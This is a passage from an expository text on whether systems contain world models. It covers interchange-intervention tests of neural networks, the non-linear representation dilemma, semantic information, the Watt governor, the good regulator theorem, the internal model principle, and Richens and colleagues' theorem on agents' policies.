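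*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies a small task that Atticus Geiger and his co-workers had used. The network receives two pairs of items and must output "yes" if the items match in both pairs or differ in both, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm for this checks the first pair for a match, then the second, and outputs "yes" if the two results agree.

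To test whether a network follows this algorithm, researchers use an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on two inputs, and in the first run they replace the part of its internal state that supposedly stores the left pair's result with the same part from the second run. The table shows what should then happen if the network follows the algorithm.

| Run | Items | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Answer |
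|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, A, B, C | yes | no | no |
| Second | D, E, F, F | no | yes | no |
| First, with the left result from the second | A, A, B, C | no (swapped in) | no | yes |

The correct answer to each input is "no", but after the swap the network should answer "yes", so it can't get this right by copying the answer from either run. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

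The researchers still need to know which part of the internal state to swap. A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so Geiger and his co-workers first apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to each variable in the algorithm, swap them, and convert the result back into activations. They train the map so that the network gives the same answers as the algorithm after swaps.

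Our choice of what to swap can mislead us even with the IDLE COUNTER. Suppose we treat its number and the signal from the sensor at 2 as a single unit called "position", and swap that unit between ticks. The shutter always responds correctly, but only because we swapped the signal along with the number.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that if we allow every reversible alignment map, the test is almost empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

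1. The possible inputs can be listed, as finite strings of text can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

For any such network and any algorithm for the task, there is an alignment map under which every interchange intervention produces the output the algorithm requires. Roughly, the second assumption means that every layer preserves all the information in the input, so a complicated enough map can compute any of the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, the map has to turn a mixture of variables from different runs back into activations. The third assumption guarantees that some activations lead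 to the required output, and the map can be built to produce them. Chalmers made a similar argument using a complete record of a system's inputs.

The assumptions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for untrained transformers if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but existing language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabularies.

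The experiments go further than the theorem because they include some networks that couldn't do the task. The matching task used a small three-layer network. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm that checks both pairs fell sharply at the third layer, which seems to show where the network stores the results. With non-linear maps, accuracy stayed close to perfect at every layer. Even when the network was untrained, the most complex map got more than 80% of swaps right.

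They also tested language models from the Pythia family on a task in which a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and later states that Kristi gave something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names come up again in the same order or the reverse. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But with non-linear maps, swaps worked perfectly in untrained models of every size, although these models contain only random numbers.

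The maps probably performed much of the computation themselves. They were trained on the answers that the algorithm requires, so they could compute those answers and find activations that made the model produce them. The same problem arises when translating a chess position into a state of a waterfall, except that here the researchers trained the map.

### Limits on the map and new cases

One reply is to restrict the map, as one restricts a probe. In the names task, the 410-million-parameter model began to succeed after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map gave almost perfect swaps throughout training, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model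 did on the task.

Some networks seem to store variables non-linearly. Researchers may miss these variables if they allow only linear maps, but if they allow all maps, they will find any variable they look for, wherever they look. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow. In the simplest cases, there are independent reasons to expect linear storage. In other cases, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity.

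Testing the maps on new cases is another way to address this problem. The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. When the researchers tested their maps on sentences with names absent from the maps' training data, accuracy was low. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than where a model stores their order. But the maps that worked on untrained models had also succeeded on held-out sentences when the names were familiar. Researchers therefore have to identify which features of the training set a map could exploit and build a test set that differs in those features.

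The Othello experiments suggest a further safeguard. Researchers can find the map without using the outputs it will later be used to explain. A probe trained only on board states cannot be fitted to the link between activations and moves. Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained network and discount whatever they find there.

### Does the test assume its conclusion?

In a footnote to *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues raise a different objection. Their own theorem recovers a model from an agent's policy without looking inside the agent. Researchers who do look inside, they note, count a feature as part of a world model if the agent adapts sensibly when someone changes the feature's internal representation. In their view, this assumes that the agent performs well under interventions. An earlier result by Richens and Everitt implies that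 an agent can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment only if it has learned a causal model of that environment. Using sensible behaviour under intervention to establish that an agent has a model therefore "risks circular reasoning".

This objection does not apply to an experiment, which tests whether a system responds sensibly to edits instead of assuming that it does. The Othello network could have ignored the edits, in which case it would have scored about 2.7 errors per position, and the IDLE COUNTER does ignore them. A test for models is meant to be one that only systems with models pass, so that does not make it circular. The objection would be serious if a theorem assumed that agents respond sensibly to every edit and concluded that they contain models, because the assumption would already include most of the conclusion.

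The footnote also moves from changes inside the agent to changes in its environment, but the COUNTER responds correctly to a change in its number without responding correctly to every change in the light. An agent can therefore behave sensibly after an internal edit and still lack the kind of adaptability that Richens and Everitt's result is about.

The objection is stronger against alignment maps that researchers train on the outputs they hope to see. These maps are trained to produce sensible behaviour under intervention, so they can do so even when the network lacks the corresponding structure. Richens and colleagues similarly warn that with supervised methods, it may be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe, or both together.

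### Scrambling the match with the environment

We can also test for a causal role without deciding what any internal state stands for. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) leave the system's states as they are, break their correlation with the environment, and measure how much worse the system becomes at staying in existence. They call the information that affects this ability *semantic information*.

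Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that the system starts in state *x* and its environment in state *y*. The intervention replaces this with *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*). Each side keeps the same range of states with the same probabilities, but knowing one no longer tells us anything about the other. Kolchinsky and Wolpert let both versions run under the same physical laws until a chosen time, and compare the system's *viability*, which they define as minus its Shannon entropy,

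*V* = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*).

Viability is high when the system is almost certain to be in one of a few states, as a living thing is, and low when it could be in any of a great many states, as it could once it has decayed to dust.

If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to crumble within a year. A hurricane moved to a different patch of warm ocean would look much the same an hour later. But birds that have hidden food and remember where will often starve if we move them to random places in the forest, because their memories, though unchanged, no longer match their surroundings. Like the distorted maze experiment that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagined, this comparison treats the match itself as the cause of success.

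A milder version scrambles only part of the correlation. In a computer model, food is in one of five places in a row, each equally likely, and an agent starts in the middle knowing exactly where the food is. This knowledge amounts to log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 2.32 bits. The agent can eat any food within one place of it, so it has no use for the difference between places 2, 3 and 4. Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the most thorough scrambling that leaves viability unchanged, and it merges exactly those three places. What remains is

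2 × (1/5) log<sub>2</sub> 5 + (3/5) log<sub>2</sub> (5/3) ≈ 1.37 bits,

so about 60% of the agent's information is semantic. Losing all of it costs 22.1 bits of viability after five time steps. Information can also have negative value, as it would for a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it.

This method needs no probe or alignment map, so a clever choice of decoder can't produce the result. But the scientist must still decide where the system ends, how long to wait, which starting probabilities to use and how to measure viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that entropy is an imperfect measure of viability, since an animal that turned into a different one could keep its entropy low without surviving as itself.

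The method can also miss information that a system holds in more than one form. The COUNTER doesn't maintain itself, so we measure the shutter's success instead of viability. If we scramble the match between its number and the light, the next flash restores it within four ticks, and over any longer period we find no loss. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's other measure, for information that arrives during the run, replaces the system's response to the environment with its average response given its current internal state. But if the COUNTER's number is right at the start, the average response is to add 1 as usual, and again we find no loss. Because the number and the flash can each make up for the loss of the other, we would have to scramble both to see that the COUNTER depends on information about where the light is. If we cut the wire to the sensor, scrambling the number does lasting damage because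 the flash can no longer correct it.

### Is the Watt governor a counterexample?

The Watt governor passes the counterfactual test. If someone lifts its spinning balls by hand, the throttle closes as if the engine were running too fast. Because the balls also track the engine's speed, the governor contains a model if covariation and a causal role are enough to make something a model.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor in 1995 to argue that a system can control something without representing it. He contrasted it with an imaginary computerized governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed and calculates a correction to the valve. That device plainly has a state that stands for the speed. In Watt's device, he argued, the arms and the engine continuously influence each other, and "representation" is too simple a word for the relation between them.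 If the arms have length *l* and spin steadily at rate ω, fast enough to lift the balls, they settle at an angle θ from the vertical given by

cos θ = *g*/(*l*ω<sup>2</sup>),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. While the speed is changing, however, the arms lag behind it, and their angle no longer gives the current speed.

William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed. His reason was that the angle varies with the speed and the valve also uses it as a stand-in for the speed, which is why the governor works. The lag doesn't seem to be a problem for this reply, since a thermometer also lags behind the temperature and we still say it shows the temperature.

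Bechtel seems right that the angle is not just accidentally connected to the speed. But by the same standard, the REFLEX represents whether the light is at 2, because its sensor's signal varies with the light and controls the shutter. If that makes it a model, so is almost any switch operated by something in the environment, and Ramsey's complaint that the word explains nothing applies again.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's conditions for ruling out trivial cases exclude both devices. At a steady speed, the governor's angle is a simple function of its input and can be read from the position of the valve. The REFLEX's signal is a copy of its input and can be read from the shutter. So neither state is learned or emergent. But these conditions mainly identify models that are surprising to find, and being required by the task doesn't stop a state from being a model.

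The more useful difference may be that the COUNTER keeps working when disconnected from its environment, while the governor does not. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, the arms drop, and nothing in the device corresponds any longer to what the engine is doing. The disconnected COUNTER still opens its shutter at the right ticks, and editing its number changes when it will open the shutter many ticks later. Covariation with a causal role seems enough for a very small state model, but it is too little for a transition model, because a state can track the present and control behaviour without containing anything about what comes next.

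## Whether good regulation requires a model

The Watt governor is a good regulator, but it contains a model only under the weaker criteria. Several researchers have still tried to prove that anything that regulates well must contain a model. Their proofs are *selection theorems*, results about what a system must be like if evolution, training or a designer has selected it for behaving in a certain way. John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposed searching for such results as a way to understand agents.

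To prove anything about models, we first have to define "model" mathematically, and the definition determines how much the theorem establishes. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) start with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral and move by small changes to a map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, and then to a subway map that gets only the connections right. They find no natural boundary between models and other things. Before choosing a definition, they admit it might seem that "one could make practically any assertion one likes", including the one in their title, and make it true by adjusting the definitions.

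### The regulator with the most predictable outcome

Conant and Ashby wanted to show that a regulator has to model what it regulates, whether or not its designer planned this. They hoped the result would give neuroscience a theoretical basis by establishing what a brain must do to keep its owner alive.

In their setup, a chance event *S* occurs, the regulator makes a response *R*, and the two together determine an outcome *Z* = ψ(*R*, *S*). For example, when a hunter shoots at a flying pheasant, *S* covers the movements of the bird and the gun, *R* is what happens in the hunter's brain, and *Z* is a hit or a miss. The probabilities *p*(*R* | *S*) describe how the regulator responds to each event. A regulator is *optimal* if it makes the entropy of the outcome,

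*H*(*Z*) = −Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *p*(*z*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*z*),

as low as possible. The entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same.

The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event *s* in two ways, one leading to outcome *z*<sub>1</sub> and the other to a different outcome *z*<sub>2</sub>. Suppose also that *z*<sub>1</sub> is at least as probable overall as *z*<sub>2</sub>.
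2. If the regulator used the response leading to *z*<sub>1</sub> slightly more often and the other slightly less, the two outcomes would become more unequal in probability. This always lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal after all. An optimal regulator's responses to any one event must therefore all lead to the same outcome. This is Conant and Ashby's lemma.
3. If the regulator still has several responses to *s*, we can pick one and have it always use that one. The outcomes stay the same, and *R* is now a function of *S*, which we can write as *R* = *h*(*S*).

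Conant and Ashby call a regulator of this kind, which randomizes only when necessary, a simplest optimal regulator. They count it as a model of *S* because its responses are the events of *S* "seen through a mapping *h*". Other regulators may do equally well without being functions of *S*, but Conant and Ashby regard these as unnecessarily complex. The philosopher Imran Thobani is less sure, pointing out in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024) that a regulator without noise could take more work to build than one with some.

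### When ignoring the environment is optimal

Two small cases show how little the definition requires. Let *S* be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let the regulator choose *R* from the same three numbers. The outcome is *S* − *R* modulo 3 in the *subtraction case* and *S* × *R* in the *multiplication case*. The table compares a regulator that copies *S* with one that always chooses 0.

| *S* | Subtraction, *R* = *S* | Subtraction, *R* = 0 | Multiplication, *R* = *S* | Multiplication, *R* = 0 |
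|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Entropy of *Z* | 0 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |

In the subtraction case, the regulator has to track *S*. Its response *R* can equal *S* or differ from it by a fixed amount modulo 3, and an observer who knows that amount can work out *S* from *R*. In the multiplication case, copying *S* produces three different outcomes, while always responding with 0 is optimal. This constant response is still a function of *S*, with *h* sending 0, 1 and 2 all to 0, so a regulator that ignores its environment counts as a "model" of it.

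Thobani makes the same point with a golfer whose ball ends up in the hole whatever she does, because of the ground's slope. She may as well hold her putter at 63 degrees every time. The angle is then a constant function of the hole's position, but it isn't a model of anything. Her putter resembles the doorstop of Virgo and colleagues, which has one unchanging belief.

Low entropy is also an odd measure of success. In the subtraction case, a regulator that always produces outcome 2 is just as optimal as one that always produces 0, even if 2 is a disaster. Thobani suggests that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part was holding the outcome steady, and that the user would choose where to hold it.

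All four shutter devices meet this definition of a model. In normal running, whether the shutter is open depends only on where the light is, so the response is a function of the environment's state. The function can assign the same response to any number of different states, and it need not preserve succession, because the theorem doesn't involve time. The theorem also implies nothing about the inside of the regulator, since the proof allows the response to depend on *S* directly. It therefore establishes only a weak form of the behavioural criterion, in which the regulator's outputs follow some rule that takes the environment's state as its input but may ignore it.

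### A memory that has to serve many goals

Wentworth proposed a repair in 2021, which *Some existing selection theorems* lists as the Gooder Regulator Theorem. In his version, the regulator can't see *S*. It receives some data *X* that bear on *S*, and has to decide what to keep in a memory *M* before it loses access to the data. Later a signal *Y* arrives and sets the goal. The regulator then chooses its response from *M* and *Y* alone. Success means high expected utility instead of low entropy, so consistently producing the same bad outcome no longer counts as good regulation.

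Suppose that a coin lands heads with probability either two-thirds or one-third, and that the two possibilities are equally likely at the start. The regulator sees three tosses. Someone then offers it a ticket that pays £1 if the coin favours heads, at a price of 20p, 50p or 80p. The regulator should buy if the probability that the coin favours heads, given the tosses, is higher than the price in pounds.

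| Tosses | Probability that the coin favours heads | Ticket at 20p | Ticket at 50p | Ticket at 80p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads | 8/9 | buy | buy | buy |
| Two heads, one tail | 2/3 | buy | buy | decline |
| One head, two tails | 1/3 | buy | decline | decline |
| Three tails | 1/9 | decline | decline | decline |

There are eight possible sequences of tosses, but the regulator needs only four memory states, one for each row, because the order of the tosses doesn't affect the probability. No two rows can share a state, because for any two there is some price at which the right decisions differ. If the price were always 50p, two states would be enough.

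Wentworth's theorem generalizes this example. It assumes that the regulator is optimal, that its memory keeps no more information than it needs, and that the possible goals are varied enough. "Varied enough" means that whenever two sets of data give different probabilities for *S*, the best response to them differs under at least one goal. Wentworth also assumes a unique best policy, mainly to keep the proof short. For any possible data *x* and *x*′,

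*M*(*x*) = *M*(*x*′) exactly when *P*(*S* | *X* = *x*) = *P*(*S* | *X* = *x*′).

If *x* and *x*′ give the same posterior, the regulator should respond to both in the same way whatever the goal, so a memory that distinguished them would hold useless information. If the posteriors differ, some goal requires different responses, so a memory that merged *x* with *x*′ would sometimes lead to the wrong response.

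This conclusion is a large improvement on Conant and Ashby's because it is about something inside the regulator. The posterior can be decoded from the memory. The memory also has a counterfactual role, since if we replaced *M*(*x*) with *M*(*x*′), the regulator would respond to every goal as if it had seen *x*′. Such a memory can't contain an unconnected part like the number in the IDLE COUNTER, because that would be surplus information.

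The conclusion depends heavily on the bottleneck, however. Everything the regulator learns from the data has to pass through *M*, and the later signal must set the goal without revealing anything new about *S*. The REFLEX doesn't meet this condition because its sensor reports on the light when it has to act, so it needs no memory of earlier positions. The memory must also be as small as possible. If storage were unlimited, the regulator could record all three tosses and work out the probability when someone offered a ticket. The posterior could still be decoded from that record, but it could already be decoded from the raw data, and the record would be only a copy of the input, as with the BUFFER.

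For a neural network, we might treat the training data as *X*, the weights as *M* and a new input as *Y*. But large networks often memorize individual training examples, so their weights are probably not minimal in this sense. Even a minimal memory doesn't have to be arranged like the probabilities it stands for. In the coin example, any four distinguishable states will do, and we can tell what each one means only from how the regulator uses it.

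### Cancelling a disturbance completely

Neither theorem requires the regulator to contain anything about how its environment changes, unless we build this into *S*. The *internal model principle* does require this. The control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published its best-known version in 1976. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reviews the work that followed from it, and describes internal models as a way for organisms and machines to embed knowledge of recurring events around them.

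An *integrator*, a device that adds up its inputs, is the simplest example. Suppose a steady crosswind pushes a ship 8 degrees off course, and the autopilot stores a correction *c*. The remaining error is *e* = 8 − *c*, and at each tick the autopilot adds this error to the correction. If the correction starts at 0, the error is 8. One tick later, the correction is 8 and the error is 0. From then on, the autopilot adds 0 at every tick, so the correction stays at 8 and the autopilot keeps steering against the wind even though it no longer detects an error.

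An autopilot that has no memory and responds only to the current error must leave some of it uncorrected. If its correction were always three times the error, the ship would settle 2 degrees off course with a correction of 6. A wind gauge would let it calculate the correction directly, but if the gauge read 10% low, the autopilot would apply 7.2 and the ship would stay 0.8 degrees off course. The integrator keeps adjusting until no error is left. Even if the rudder delivers only 90% of each correction, the stored number rises to about 8.9 and the ship ends up on course.

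Francis and Wonham prove that if a linear controller removes the error completely, and still does so after small changes in the system it controls, then it must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For a steady wind, that process keeps the value constant, which is what the integrator does when the error is zero.

A disturbance that varies as a sine wave requires an *oscillator*. Suppose the wave repeats every four ticks, so its value two ticks from now is the negative of its current value. At each tick, the controller adds the current error to the current correction, reverses the sign of the sum, and stores the result as the correction to use two ticks later. The table compares this oscillator with the integrator for a wave of amplitude 5.

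| Tick | Disturbance | Integrator's correction | Remaining error | Oscillator's correction | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | −3 | 4 | −7 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | −4 | −3 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | −4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The integrator always corrects for the previous value, so it never catches up. The oscillator gets the wave's height and timing from its first two errors and then needs no further input. Its designer had to supply the wave's period, and if the real wave repeated every five ticks instead, some error would always remain.

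Conant and Ashby concluded that a controller that responds only to errors can succeed only partially. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain makes its muscles and liver generate more heat when its blood gets colder. This reflex can act only after the blood has cooled, whereas nerves in the skin can detect a cold wind early enough to prevent the cooling. Conant and Ashby's conclusion is right for disturbances that nobody could predict from their past. But if the disturbance is steady or periodic, such a controller makes only a few errors, all at the start.

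The case for a model is much stronger for the integrator and the oscillator than for a constant response. With the error signal cut after tick 2, the oscillator continues to cancel the wave, just as the disconnected COUNTER continues to work the shutter. Editing the oscillator's stored values changes its later corrections accordingly. These controllers therefore meet the structural criterion, and their internal copies also pass the tests of predictive use and counterfactual role.

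### A bacterium that adapts to its surroundings

The bacterium *E. coli* contains a chemical version of the integrator. It swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. When the concentration of an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate rises, the bacterium tumbles less and so tends to keep going. If the concentration then stays at the higher level, the bacterium soon returns to almost exactly its old rate of tumbling. This adaptation, part of *chemotaxis*, lets it respond to the next change.

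In a model that Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler published in 1997, tumbling depends on the activity *A* of the cell's receptors, which the attractant reduces. One enzyme attaches methyl groups to the receptors at a constant rate *a*, and this makes them more active. Another enzyme removes the groups, but only from active receptors, at a rate *bA*. The methylation level *m* therefore changes at the rate

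d*m*/d*t* = *a* − *bA*.

The methylation level stops changing only when *A* = *a*/*b*, whatever the concentration of the attractant. Tau-Mu Yi and his co-workers pointed out in 2000 that this is integral feedback. The methylation level adds up past departures from normal activity, just as the autopilot's correction adds up past errors.

Each steady concentration has its own methylation level, so an observer could work out one from the other. The level also controls how the cell responds. As a transition model, however, it represents only the simplest possible rule, that the background stays constant. If the attractant keeps rising, this kind of integrator lags behind, and the receptors can't return to their normal activity until the rise stops.

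### A version without equations

Wonham also gave an abstract version of the principle that applies to any deterministic system, linear or not. Let *x* be the joint state of the controller and everything it interacts with, α(*x*) the next joint state, and γ(*x*) the part that belongs to the controller. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- *Regulation*: the joint system has reached a set of good states and stays in it.
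- *Autonomy*: within the good states, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. Wonham's reason is that the controller receives nothing except an error signal, which is zero when all is well.
- *Detectability*: two different good joint states never produce the same endless sequence of controller states.

Suppose two good joint states share a controller state. Autonomy implies that all their later controller states are also the same, and detectability then implies that the two joint states are identical. Each controller state therefore occurs with only one environment state, and stepping the controller forward mirrors stepping the environment forward. This is the homomorphism condition. If each environment state also occurs with only one controller state, the match is an isomorphism.

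The proof uses the good states only to mark out where the other two assumptions have to hold, and doesn't rely on their being good. The REFLEX regulates the shutter perfectly without meeting those assumptions. If we describe its internal state as "fired" or "silent", it is silent both when the light is at 0 and when it is at 1. At the next tick it stays silent in one case and fires in the other, so its next state doesn't depend only on its present one. The COUNTER does meet the assumptions, because in normal running a flash arrives only when the number was about to become 0 anyway.

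Two devices that we might want to exclude also qualify. The IDLE COUNTER's number qualifies as a "controller" although it controls nothing, because the assumptions don't require a controller to have any effect. The BUFFER qualifies because each of its four normal sets of readings is always followed by the same next set. That makes it autonomous in the sense used here, which is only that we could predict the next state from the present one. The device doesn't have to keep going by itself.

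### A bicycle spring and a rock

Thobani's paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese* bases an objection on this last weakness. He describes a bicycle with a suspension spring. The terrain under the front wheel is the environment, the spring is the controller, and regulation is perfect whenever the bicycle is level. The slope halves at every step and becomes zero once it is small enough. Each height of the terrain compresses the spring to a different length, so the spring's states match the terrain's one to one and follow one another in the same order, and every assumption holds.

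But the spring matches the terrain only because the terrain is pushing on it. Nothing in the bicycle uses the spring's length to predict a height, and nobody could run the spring by itself to find out what terrain comes next. The BUFFER is a less extreme case, since it can run without the light for a few ticks.

An obvious reply is to strengthen autonomy, so that the environment has no causal effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani answers with the example of a rock on a beach, where the waves alternate between HIGH and LOW. If the wave at time 0 is HIGH, it throws the rock far up the beach, and if it is LOW, the rock sinks to the seabed. No later wave affects the rock. The rock also contains a clock in Chalmers's sense, perhaps because of the radiation it emits. We can then group "on the beach at an even time" with "on the seabed at an odd time", which both correspond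 to a HIGH wave, and group the other two states, which correspond to a LOW one. The grouped states match the waves forever without any further contact.

The rock's location works like Chalmers's dial, except that the first wave sets it. Thobani argues that the rock still isn't a model, because the rock doesn't use the correspondence for anything and a person could use the correspondence only with an independent way to recognize the groups. Since the clock never repeats a state, a list of the states in each group would be infinitely long.

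The objection about the list is weaker than the objection about use. If part of the clock alternated between two states, like the last digit of a binary counter, a person would need a list of only four entries to read the waves from the rock. The rock would then be a good instrument for predicting waves, although nothing in the rock would use it.

Thobani concludes from these cases that a model must make predictions about its target that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. This is close to combining the requirement of predictive use with Shea's requirement that the system exploit the correspondence. Thobani thinks a model may also have to run offline to some degree, though not completely, since a controller that drifts off course will receive an error signal again.

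He shows why the looser definition matters with two examples of researchers drawing conclusions that don't follow from the theorems. The psychologist Martin Seligman and his co-authors cite Conant and Ashby to argue that the brain must build and use a model of its environment. By a model they mean something that can simulate possible futures, which is far more than a function of *S*. In his advice to new graduate students, the roboticist Christopher Atkeson cites both Conant and Ashby and the internal model principle as showing that learning an optimal policy means learning a model.

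Thobani's objection is weaker against Francis and Wonham's linear version. Neither the rock nor the idle number regulates anything, whereas a linear controller has to produce the signal that cancels the disturbance. If the disturbance continues while the error stays at zero, that signal must come from the controller's own stored state. The integrator and the oscillator therefore seem to satisfy his demand, although the abstract definition doesn't guarantee this.

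### The controller's states as beliefs

If a model has to make predictions, we can ask whether a controller's states count as predictions. Baltieri and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, connect the principle's notion of a model with interpretation maps, which assign beliefs to a system's internal states. They find the connection somewhat surprising because "model" means quite different things in Bayesian statistics and control theory.

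Virgo and colleagues attribute beliefs to a controller by letting each controller state stand for the set of environment states that occur with it while regulation is good. Under Wonham's assumptions, each set has only one member, so the controller is always certain of the environment's state. It also never has to revise a belief in response to evidence, because it receives no new information while the error is zero.

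Systems covered by the principle therefore also meet the interpretive criterion, and in a stronger form than in the 2025 theorem of Virgo and colleagues, because the beliefs have to change whenever the environment does. But we can construct the same beliefs for the bicycle spring and the rock. Those beliefs are consistent and true, but they explain nothing about what either object does.

### Attempts to get more from the principle

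Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, want to prove that any system good at achieving goals contains a world model. In *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle*, Alfred Harwood examines whether the principle could supply such a proof. He finds the mathematics sound and likes that the controller has to model how its environment changes, not only its present state. But he concludes that the principle doesn't help much as it stands.

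The theorem describes only a controller that has already succeeded. It applies only within the good states, so the controller may have no model of the bad ones, and the theorem doesn't explain how the controller got from bad states to good ones. An agent that steers the world towards a goal has to deal with the states that come before the goal is reached. Harwood also doubts that zero error is realistic, since in many control systems the error becomes small but never disappears. We could treat small errors as zero, but in some systems they might add up.

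A controller that runs without input can't track random events for long. If the waves on Thobani's beach stopped alternating regularly, for example, the rock would soon fall out of step with them. Conant and Ashby's theorem describes a regulator that responds to random events but doesn't model how one leads to the next, while the internal model principle describes a controller that models the sequence but doesn't respond to unexpected events. Harwood would like a theorem that combines the two and explicitly includes the actions by which the controller affects its surroundings.

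He also requires a causal link from the world to the model. He imagines two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, whose states match perfectly. Under the principle, each models the other, but if someone moves the hands of the Brighton clock, the one in Aberystwyth doesn't change. The requirement seems reasonable for an agent, which has to track changes in its environment, but it is too strict for models in general. Kelvin's tide predictor wouldn't respond if someone built a dam across the estuary, but until then it would be an excellent model of the tide.

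Another researcher has since reworked the principle by asking how much we can infer about the environment's dynamics from the controller's plans, meaning the state it will enter next from each joint state. For the COUNTER, a stored 1 means that the next number will be 2. If we also know that the device and the light stay in normal running, we can infer that the light will then be at 2. Without that knowledge, the light could be anywhere. We can therefore infer the dynamics from the controller's plans only if we also know which states the system stays in.

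This version covers bad states as well as good ones, but it doesn't require the controller to succeed at anything. A controller that always plans the same state satisfies it and reveals almost nothing. The theorem by Richens and colleagues that inspired this version requires success at many different goals.

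## Whether a capable agent's policy contains a model

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent can achieve enough different goals, an observer who knows its policy, including how its actions depend on the goal it is given, could work out a model of how its environment changes. This complements planning, in which a planner works out a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer works out an agent's goals from its policy and a model.

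The four shutter devices don't take goals as input, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Suppose instead that the light moves only when an agent presses a button. The green button always moves it forward one position. The red button does the same, except at position 0, where it moves the light to 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it at 0. The agent can see where the light is.

### Goals, failure rates and what counts as a model

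The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent observes the state completely and can reach any state from any other through some series of actions. The probability that a given action takes the environment from one state to another stays the same over time.

The simplest goals are to reach a particular state or to take a particular action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine several of these in sequence or as alternatives. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine by a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

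The agent may fall short of the best possible policy, within a limit set by its *failure rate* δ. If the best policy would achieve a goal with probability 0.6, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.54. This limit applies to every goal up to some depth *n*.

Richens and colleagues use "model" to mean a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities, with a limit on the error in each. This is a transition model, not a state model like the board in the Othello network.

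### What the first press reveals

An observer wants to find the probability *P* that pressing the red button advances the light from position 0. The light is now at position 2, and she offers the agent a choice of two tasks. In the first, it must press red, then try the red button ten times with the light at position 0, and at most *k* of those tries must advance the light. In the second, it must press green, then make the same ten tries, and more than *k* must advance the light. After the first press, the agent can't improve its chances, because each try succeeds with probability *P* whatever the agent does between tries. The table shows its chances on each task when *P* is 0.7.

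| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Better first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | green |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | green |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | green |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | red |

The observer repeats the offer with different values of *k*. An optimal agent changes from green to red at *k* = 7, so the probability she was looking for is 0.7. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to make the same choices. An agent with δ = 0.5 could press either button when *k* is 6 or 7, but it would still have to press green at 5 and red at 8. Her estimate would then be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

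The general bound comes from the same reasoning. Let *N* be the number of attempts and *k*\* the smallest *k* at which the agent presses red. Pressing red at *k*\* keeps within the failure rate only if the chance of at most *k*\* successes is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Pressing green at *k*\* − 1 does so only if the chance of *k*\* or more successes is at least that large too. So *k*\* can't be far out in either tail of the distribution. By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, it lies within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the expected number of successes, *NP*. Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the first press takes one, so the depth *n* is 2*N* + 1. The estimate *P̂* = *k*\*/*N* therefore satisfies

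|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

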